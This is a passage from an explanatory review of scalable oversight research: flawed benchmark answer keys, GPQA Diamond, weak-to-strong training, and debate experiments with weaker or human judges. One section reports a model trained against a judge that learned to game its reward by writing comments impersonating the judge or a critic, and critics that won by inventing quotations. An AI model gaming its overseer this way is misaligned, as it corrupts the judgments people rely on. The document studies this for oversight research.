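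When the key is wrong, a judge can even score better by trusting the model too much. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the key on flawed questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized these questions and their official answers. If so, a judge who correctly rejects the model's wrong answer scores worse than one who accepts it without checking.

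Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by using only questions that have passed a review. Chang and colleagues started with questions that Gema and colleagues had approved, then checked by hand the ones that OpenAI's o1 model got wrong. Automatic checks alone are less reliable. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested two versions of such a check on 373 questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. One caught two of the nine, and the other caught four.

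Undetected errors can spread to newer tests. Some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro, a harder version released in 2024. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors from MMLU-Pro's answer key into benchmarks that reuse its questions.

MMLU no longer works as a sandwiching task for the best current models, because experts don't outperform them on it. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a 2026 score of 92.4% for GPT-5.2, which is above the expert estimate. An experimenter can still use a weaker model, as Bowman and colleagues did. The answer key is also too unreliable to test whether judges can catch the best models' mistakes. GPT-5.2 disagrees with the key on 7.6% of questions. If the model handles flawed questions like the perfect expert in the table, between a third and two thirds of these disagreements come from flaws in the questions or the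 key, and a judge who sided with the key would be wrong in many of them.

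## Expert-written questions that resist web search

Participants working alone in the first sandwiching experiment could not search the web, but a real supervisor would have a browser, a calculator and as much time as the decision warranted. In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues warn that an oversight method may succeed on tasks that are hard only because information or searching is limited, but fail on more complex real tasks.

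A judge with a 90-second limit mostly needs more time, and an adviser can help just by pointing to the right page. A judge who still can't answer after searching for half an hour needs an explanation they can follow, or a good reason to trust somebody else's answer. Anyone supervising a model that knows far more chemistry than they do will need the same.

A search-resistant question is one that skilled non-experts mostly get wrong even with unrestricted web access. The best-known collection is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which Rein, Hou and colleagues built in 2023. The team included Pang, Michael and Bowman, who had worked on QuALITY, on the debates with hidden stories, and on the first sandwiching experiment.

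### Two experts and three non-experts

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the four-option multiple-choice questions. A second expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once. A third expert answered the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried the question with full access to the web. They could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

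The experts checking the questions chose the official answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34% of the time, as Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, also report. Guessing would give 25%. If the non-experts either worked out the answer or guessed at random, they worked out only about 12% of the answers:

$$k+0.25(1-k)=0.34 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k=0.12$$

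One question is about two quantum states that last $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ seconds. It asks how far apart their energies could be if a physicist is to tell them clearly apart, and offers $10^{-4}$, $10^{-8}$, $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-11}$ electronvolts. The shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is. For the shorter-lived state, the spread is roughly

$$\Delta E\approx\frac{\hbar}{\tau}\approx\frac{6.6\times10^{-16}\ \text{eV s}}{10^{-9}\ \text{s}}\approx 7\times10^{-7}\ \text{eV}$$

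Only $10^{-4}$ is larger than this. A physicist can work this out with one line of arithmetic, but someone who has never heard that lifetime affects energy may not know what to search for.

GPQA cost about $120,000, with experts earning almost $100 an hour. The standard set has 448 questions, so each cost about $270, compared with $18 for a HARD question in QuALITY. Experts were also hard to recruit because they usually have good jobs and little need for extra income.

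For FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues used a much simpler check on their medical exam questions, keeping a question only if its answer didn't appear on the first page of Google results. This removes questions that anyone could look up, but it doesn't show that a layperson with half an hour would fail to answer the rest.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* objects that the non-expert test favors narrow specialist knowledge over reasoning. This is reasonable, since the surest way to stump a clever non-expert is to ask about something only specialists learn. The problem matters less for oversight experiments than for ranking models, because missing knowledge is one way a supervisor can fall short. However, a method that works on GPQA may not help a judge who knows all the relevant facts but can't follow a long argument.

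### What counts as a Diamond question

Most researchers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Rein and colleagues selected. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, both experts had to answer each question correctly and most non-experts had to get it wrong. Vals AI's leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), gives an equivalent rule, in which the experts had to be right and at most one of the three non-experts could be.

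The actual rule for experts was looser. A question could also qualify if one expert was right and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The reported scores fit this version. LabIndex, an unsigned website that tracks benchmarks, gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. Under the strict rule it would have been 100%, because the experts' answers decided which questions got in. If both experts were right on a share $x$ of the questions and exactly one was right on the rest, then

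$$x+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)=0.813 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx0.63$$

If the 81.3% is accurate, about 74 of the 198 questions got in with one correct expert and one explained mistake.

Another common error is to quote 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does. Both figures describe all submitted questions, before any filtering. Non-experts can't have scored 34% on Diamond, because at most one of the three who tried each question answered correctly, which limits their accuracy to 33.3%. An experimenter who uses these figures for Diamond will probably underestimate the difficulty gap.

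New experts did worse on Diamond than the original ones. In 2024, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for testing software, lists 69.7% as the expert baseline but credits that figure to the original GPQA paper.

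Some drop was to be expected, because Rein and colleagues picked the questions their own experts got right, sometimes by luck. One group's specialties may also have matched the questions more closely than the other's.

### Is the question hard or the key wrong?

Across all the questions submitted, experts disagreed with the official answer 35% of the time. Rein and colleagues read every expert's response and found that in a quarter of these cases the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

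$$0.65+0.25(0.35)\approx0.74$$

The remaining 26% could be hard questions that experts got wrong without realizing it, or questions with a wrong key or no clear answer. Average accuracy can't separate the two, but how often two experts both miss the same question can help. If every key is right and each expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, two experts working independently would both miss 12% of the questions. If instead 26% of the keys are wrong and no expert ever matches a wrong key, experts would have to get 88% of the sound questions right to average 65%. They would then both miss about 27% of all questions.

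Double misses limit how many keys could be wrong, but they don't prove that a key is wrong, because experts may both fail on a very hard question. Disagreement can have other causes too. Recchia and colleagues point out that most of the clinicians who checked the medical part of FindTheFlaws worked in the UK, while the exam assumes American practice.

Experts can also agree on the answer to a faulty question. One GPQA question asks for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, which describe how noise changes the state. The first expert accepted the official answer, blamed a careless mistake for missing it and said they liked the question a lot. The second pointed out that Kraus operators belong to channels, not states. The question also had a mathematical error, but a physicist could still find the intended answer by checking which option met the necessary conditions. A strong model can likewise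 learn to guess what the writer meant.

Recchia and colleagues had 20 specialists, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, recheck all of Diamond. They marked seven questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the writers. For several of the seven, one of the original experts had already expressed doubt. The true error rate may be higher, because the specialists reviewed a worked solution based on the writer's own explanation, and accepting a solution is easier than reaching the same answer independently. LabIndex reports that the research organization Epoch AI estimates at least 90% of the questions are valid. Someone with perfect knowledge would therefore probably match the answer key between 90% and 97% of the time.

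The choice of ceiling strongly affects reported results. Suppose a judge gets 30% of Diamond questions right alone and 50% with help.

| Ceiling | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recruited experts | 69.7% | 0.50 |
| The original experts, after selection | 81.3% | 0.39 |
| Someone with perfect knowledge, if 4% of questions are lost to flaws | 96% | 0.30 |

OpenAI's figure is the best estimate of how a typical expert would do, because its experts had no part in choosing the questions. But the last row is a better ceiling for estimating how much room for improvement is left, especially when the adviser is a model that outperforms the experts.

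### Selecting questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (2025), described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), is a newer and larger set of expert-written questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI worked with a large group of contributors to collect 2,500 questions across many academic subjects, because models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. They kept questions that the leading models got wrong, but did not test whether non-experts with web access would also fail.

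This is a sensible way to build a hard test for models, but it causes two problems for oversight experiments. First, nobody knows how well a non-expert judge would do unaided, so the experimenter has to measure it. Second, the questions were designed so that models of the time would tend to get them wrong, while a sandwiching experiment needs a model whose advice is often right.

Filtering by model failure also concentrates wrong answer keys among the questions that are kept, as speed validation does in QuALITY. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models match a wrong key only 5% of the time. If models can answer 70% of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys among the questions that survive is

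$$\frac{0.05(0.95)}{0.05(0.95)+0.95(0.30)}\approx0.14$$

If the models can answer 90% of the sound questions, the 0.30 becomes 0.10 and the share of wrong keys rises to a third, even though the contributors are no more careless. As models improve, filtering out the questions they can answer removes more of the sound ones and leaves the faulty ones, so the need for expert checking grows.

Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that applies AI to biology, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI, and found that published research contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models couldn't answer, and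 released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The exam's makers then did their own check and found errors in 18%, according to the forum discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The same discussion mentions disagreement rates of 18% to 25% on a health-related subset. The checks covered different questions and used different standards, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Even the lowest is several times the 3.5% that Recchia and colleagues found in Diamond, though their specialists could see a worked solution.

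An error rate of 18% in the answer key would be a serious problem for an oversight experiment. When the key is wrong, the experimenter marks correct judges wrong and counts the debater defending the true answer as the dishonest one, so a debate that worked looks like a failure.

Experimenters can look for suspicious questions without asking an expert to check every one. *Fantastic Bugs*, from Stanford AI Lab, compares many models' answers to each question. On a sound question, models with high overall scores should usually do better than models with low ones. If the stronger models do worse, the answer key may be wrong. A language model then reads the flagged questions, and experts review the likely errors. This method works best while models still differ in ability. It may miss a wrong answer that strong models have memorized, since they would match the key more often than weak models do.

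The table compares these filters with the speed test behind QuALITY.

| Question set | Who or what had to fail | Unwanted questions that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, HARD questions | Most readers, in 45 seconds | Questions that are merely slow to answer |
| GPQA Diamond | At least two of three non-experts with web access | Questions about facts known only to specialists |
| Medical questions in FindTheFlaws | GPT-4, on 80% of the questions; also, a Google search whose first page lacked the answer | Questions with a wrong or disputed key |
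| Humanity's Last Exam | Leading models at the time | Questions with a wrong key, and perhaps some that non-experts could answer |

A question with a wrong answer key can pass any test that only requires people to get it wrong, because correct answers are marked as mistakes. GPQA Diamond contains fewer of these questions because experts also had to choose the answer in the key. This expert check is the expensive part of the process.

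### Are these safety benchmarks?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that many tests presented as measures of AI safety mostly measure general ability. A company could then train a larger model and claim its higher score as progress on safety. The paper examines GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets that researchers often use for scalable oversight.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU and sets of mathematics problems. They then calculated a capability score for each model, using the single weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Finally, they measured how closely the ranking of models on each safety test matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings.

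The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY. The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two datasets looked like ordinary ability tests. QuALITY scores also had a correlation of 91.6% with the computation used to train each model. Ren and colleagues conclude that the datasets add little beyond a measure of general ability, and that many oversight methods developed with them are repackaged ways of making models more capable.

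Ren and colleagues are right that a high GPQA score is no evidence that a model is safe, but the people who built GPQA never claimed it was. Ren and colleagues' own paper quotes the benchmark's stated purpose, which is that the difficulty of its questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Such an experiment measures how often a judge is right with and without a particular method. The model's own score only shows whether it is a suitable adviser. A high correlation between GPQA scores and capability is even desirable here, because sandwiching needs a task on which more capable models do better.

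The objection is stronger against badly controlled experiments. A judge's assisted accuracy also rises when the model advising them gets better. If a team introduces a new oversight method and a stronger model at the same time, and judges improve from 60% to 75%, the method may have contributed nothing. Comparing debate with consultancy avoids this problem if the same model argues in both, as in the study by Khan and colleagues.

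### Scores in late 2026

GPT-4o scored 50.6% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), well below the experts OpenAI recruited. The same announcement introduced o1, which scored 77.3% and became the first model to beat the experts. Its lead came from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry.

Scores have since approached the limit set by errors in the questions. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%, a difference of half a question out of 198. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the test because the test no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the benchmark as "clearly saturated".

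In September 2024, o1-preview scored 92.3% on MMLU, above the estimated expert score. GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, at 92.4%. Flawed questions may explain much of this plateau.

Testers have largely stopped using QuALITY. Artificial Analysis doesn't include it among its several dozen evaluations. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when given the story, so a current model with the text should have little trouble.

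| Question set | People without full access or expertise | Experts or careful readers | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (crowdworkers) | 89.8% (estimate) | 92.4% (GPT-5.2) |
| QuALITY | 48.2% (45 seconds with the text) | 93.5% (panels of three, no time limit) | 92.5% (GPT-4-Turbo, on selected questions with two options) |
| GPQA Diamond | At most 33% (with web access) | 69.7% (OpenAI's recruits) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

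This progress affects the QuALITY gap least. A judge who can't see the story knows no more about it when models improve, and anyone with the text can still check the answer. On GPQA, the experts were supposed to be the more capable group, and they no longer are.

Even the non-experts' score has become harder to interpret. In 2023, non-experts with half an hour on the web scored close to chance. Today, a non-expert who pastes a Diamond question into one of the best models will get the official answer about 95% of the time. Experimenters who want to measure unaided accuracy must therefore ban AI tools, including the AI-written answers that search engines now display. This ban is the kind of artificial restriction that allowing web access had removed. The questions are also leaking onto the web. Vals AI, for example, prints the one about the two quantum states in full.

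### When the model passes the experts

Sandwiching requires a model that performs better than non-experts but worse than experts, and the best models now outscore both groups on GPQA. Researchers can still score the judge against the answer key, because the specialist who wrote each question recorded an answer and other experts checked it. But the scores of experts who answer the questions without seeing the key can no longer serve as the standard for the judge and model to reach.

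The usual measure stops making sense as a result. Take a judge who scores 30% alone and then accepts every answer from a model that is right 96.3% of the time. With OpenAI's experts as the ceiling, the share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{96.3-30}{69.7-30}\approx1.67$$

This judge scores far above full marks without checking anything. Even with a ceiling of 96%, it would score about 1. The relevant baseline is accepting every answer, which a judge can beat only by catching the model's mistakes.

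A model that scores 96.3% leaves judges few mistakes to catch, since it disagrees with the key on only about seven of the 198 questions. Recchia and colleagues also marked seven questions as unreliable. The two sets may differ, but an experimenter can't assume that the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with the key. With so few cases, no realistic number of judges would give a precise estimate of how well people catch the model's errors on other questions.

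One solution is to use an older or smaller model. Vals AI's archive lists Llama 3.3 70B at 50.0% and GPT-4.1 at 65.4%, and both scores fall between those of the non-experts and OpenAI's experts. Recchia and colleagues defend using saturated datasets this way because the experiment can still show whether a weak judge learns to evaluate a mid-level model. They also say methods that work on unsaturated tasks are more likely to carry over to future models.

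Experimenters can also make the strongest models argue for wrong answers. In consultancy, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who accepts everything is right only half the time, however capable the adviser is. Researchers have run debates on GPQA this way, with language models as judges. Planting flaws in solutions has the same effect. Recchia and colleagues wrote deceptive solutions to the Diamond questions partly for such experiments. Both approaches use the answer key to create errors instead of waiting for the model to make them, so the errors may differ from the model's own, as with planted bugs.

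A third option is to write harder questions, but it is getting harder to find experts who can beat the models on GPQA-style questions. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of four features that reasoning tests used to have: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and experts who outperform AI. Long tasks and questions with images can keep human experts ahead for a while. Giving up easy grading removes the answer key, so the experimenter would need a panel of human judges and would have to deal with their disagreements.

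Experimenters can establish ground truth without an expert who knows the answer, because some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Epoch AI collects mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can test a proposed solution. In an oversight experiment, however, a judge who could run the program would not need an oversight method. The experimenter would have to withhold the program, so the judge's disadvantage would again depend on restricted access.

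## Using weaker models as judges

When experts no longer outperform the best models, an experimenter can still create a skill gap by choosing a less capable judge. The easiest one to find is a smaller or older language model. It can read the whole question and every argument and still be worse at the task than the models it judges, so the experimenter doesn't need to hide information from it.

Model judges are also cheap and fast. An experiment with people can take weeks to set up, and each person may need tens of minutes for a hard question. A model can work through a large question set in hours. Unlike a person, it keeps no memory of earlier sessions, so it can judge the same question three times: once alone, once with one adviser and once after a debate.

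The stronger model still has to be wrong often enough that accepting all its answers is a bad strategy. Experimenters therefore make it argue for wrong answers, or choose tasks on which it often makes mistakes unprompted.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used weak models as teachers. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, and it made some mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. The difficulty gap is the difference between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy of this last copy.

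Students almost always did better than their teachers, an effect Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have repeated every mistake and recovered none of the gap. The students probably did better because these large models had already learned much of what they needed in earlier training, so the labels mainly had to specify the task.

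On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. The researchers then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the task closest to everyday oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, simple training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

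When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the teacher's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on the ChatGPT task and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues listed two reasons why their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model:

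- **Copying the supervisor.** A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger they were, the less often they copied the teacher's errors.
- **Human answers in the training data.** The large models had probably read human solutions to similar tasks. Nobody will have written solutions to tasks that only a superhuman model can do, so its knowledge of them may be harder to bring out.

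To address the second problem, they used labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to train a model that had previously learned from images without category labels. That model still did much better than AlexNet. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the method theoretically and traces its main limits to the weak model and the training objective.

In these experiments, the weak model labels the examples without help. Scalable oversight methods such as debate try to improve its judgments first.

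### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

Most early debate experiments used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the results also hold when nothing is hidden, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million language model calls.

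| Task | Content | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Nothing |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, with programs as answers | Nothing |
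| PrOntoQA | Logic problems about invented facts | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

Every question had two options. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and four models acted as judges. All four judges are now far behind the best models, but only the differences between them matter here.

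Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The harder test is whether a judge does better after a debate than when answering the question directly. The table gives the results for the text-only tasks.

| Judge | Text hidden: debate compared with answering directly | Nothing hidden: debate compared with answering directly |
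|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even on the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text. On the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could act as judge, debate made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues argue that two of the judges provide little evidence about oversight when nothing is hidden from them. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so there was no gap in ability between judge and debaters. This is reasonable, but it leaves only GPT-3.5, which showed a small benefit, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which showed no benefit distinguishable from chance.

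The transcripts suggest that the judge was often the limiting factor. The researchers read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't make use of the point. In 12 misjudged TruthfulQA debates, the most common problem was an ambiguous question, which accounted for six of the mistakes.

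Asking judges to write out their reasoning before deciding made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Extra rounds of debate didn't help either.

### One question set, two kinds of gap

GPQA appears in both groups, which shows that one set of questions can produce either kind of gap. In the plain version, the judge and the debaters see the same question and options, but the debaters know more science and reason better, which is a skill gap. In the other version, the debaters also receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which adds an information gap because the judge can't read it. The debaters can quote from the explanation, and a program checks that the quotations are real.

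One GPQA question is about telling apart the energies of two short-lived quantum states. In the plain version, the honest debater has to know the rule linking lifetime to energy, apply it, and convince a judge who knows less physics. The dishonest debater can offer an equally technical calculation with an error in it. With the explanation, the honest debater could quote the sentence that states the rule, while the dishonest debater would have to quote selectively from a text that contradicts their answer. The judge might then choose correctly without following the physics.

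The explanation also changes what the debaters know. A debater defending the right answer without it may not know why that answer is right, and may defend it badly. The difference between the two versions therefore combines the effect of better-informed debaters with the effect of quotable evidence. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding a third version in which the debaters read the explanation but cannot quote it.

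### Measuring whether honesty pays

Judge accuracy can be misleading when the adviser is usually right. Kenton and colleagues also studied sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the tasks with a hidden text, it chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges mostly agreed with it whether it was right or wrong, and were more accurate than after debates in which one debater chose its own side. But they caught the consultant's mistakes far less often than they caught that debater's.

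*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case of this problem, a hypothetical method in which the adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be right equally often without any oversight.

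They propose measuring how much better an adviser does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the adviser argue for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the adviser argue for that one. These come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1.

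Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the adviser defends it, and the false answer 0.6 when the adviser defends that. Using natural logarithms, the difference is

$$\log 0.8-\log 0.6\approx0.29$$

The positive result means that the adviser gains by telling the truth. But the judge sides with the adviser in both conversations, so its accuracy depends entirely on how often the adviser is honest. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, which correctly shows that the adviser gains nothing by being honest.

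The logarithms cause trouble at low probabilities. A judge who gives the true answer 0.02 and the false one 0.01 has a score difference of 0.69, more than twice the figure in the example, despite believing the adviser in neither case. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, mainly because logarithms become infinite when a probability is zero. It simplifies to

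$$2(p_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}})$$

This gives 0.4 for the first judge and 0.02 for the second, which is a more sensible comparison.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some advisers had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave advisers the strongest incentive to be honest. Consultancy did worse than a baseline that scored advisers only on whether they agreed with what the judge already believed. The researchers suspect that conversation made this judge easier to manipulate.

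Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues present this as a small demonstration. Using a calculator to create the skill gap also makes for a weak test, because giving one to the judge would remove that part of the gap. The measure also relies on models being able to act out honest and dishonest advice convincingly when told to.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use two sets of tasks on which strong models still make their own mistakes. The first has 976 programming problems, and a program is correct if it passes the tests. The second has 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if it matches the hidden solution exactly.

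One copy of the stronger model proposes an answer, and another copy acts as a critic that agrees or disagrees with it. The weaker model sees the whole problem and judges whether the answer is correct. Neither copy of the stronger model has to defend a position it would not choose. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If 74% of the proposed answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which scores correct and incorrect answers separately and then averages the two scores. Each score is

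$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For the incorrect answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge that approves everything scores 0.85 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for an average of 0.43.

The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked something out for itself, among the verdicts it got right.

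| Task | Debater and judge | Problems solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
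| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Debate helped three pairs and had no significant effect on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

The gap between how many problems the debater and the judge can solve doesn't explain which pairs benefited. On code, the gap was 13 points for the two smaller Qwen models, which gained nothing, and 8.5 points for the two larger ones. Recognizing a correct answer is often easier than producing one. Models that solved 60% to 74% of problems classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. A judge that solves far fewer problems than the debater may therefore be just as good at checking a solution,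 so experimenters should measure the judge's unaided accuracy on the decision it will make.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without checking it. With only five pairs, this could be a coincidence. Even if the critic's lead over the judge had nothing to do with whether debate helped, the three pairs that benefited would have the three largest leads one time in ten. The two conditions also always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough.

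A difference in what debaters and judges know could explain why Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that results differed between tasks with and without a hidden text. Debaters who can read a hidden text almost always know something useful that the judge doesn't. When everyone sees the same question, the debaters may have no such advantage, so the experimenter has to measure whether they do. The judge must also be able to use what it learns, and Gemma 7B did not benefit from debate even when the text was hidden.

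Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole improvement, and removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairs.

### Training a model against its judge

All these debate experiments used fixed models. In real training, a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward came from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

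The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The larger model started training slightly below that level but soon overtook it. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

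When the researchers trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx0.45$$

This calculation starts from training without a critic and does not use the judge's own accuracy. The gap is also less than five points, so the share is imprecise. The finding that accuracy stayed near its peak is more useful, because people without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

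The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

The researchers could also adjust the skill gap. They weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. A rebuttal after the critique improved the results with this judge, but had made no difference with the normal one. However, the critic often won by inventing quotations or errors, and the rebuttals used capital letters and accusations, so higher accuracy didn't mean that the models had learned to argue honestly.

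### People and models on the same questions

A model can stand in for a human judge only if both respond to help in the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges on claims about ten scientific and technical topics, including mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair.

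The study used 507 human judges in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people talked to a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate group's gain looks larger because the group started low. Guessing would have scored 50%, but about half the group held a false belief about the general topic, and the false statements fitted that belief. Those people were right only 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterward. The rest improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

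Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other judges. Including their answers from before the discussion gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after reading the debate. Of these, 58 switched to the true statement and 25 switched away from it. The net gain of 10 points is smaller than in the main experiment but about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because few people talked to the consultant. The change in accuracy was about 13 points better with debate, which is only 1.6 times the standard error.

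The models started from a very different position.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main experiment | 41.3% | 57.6% |
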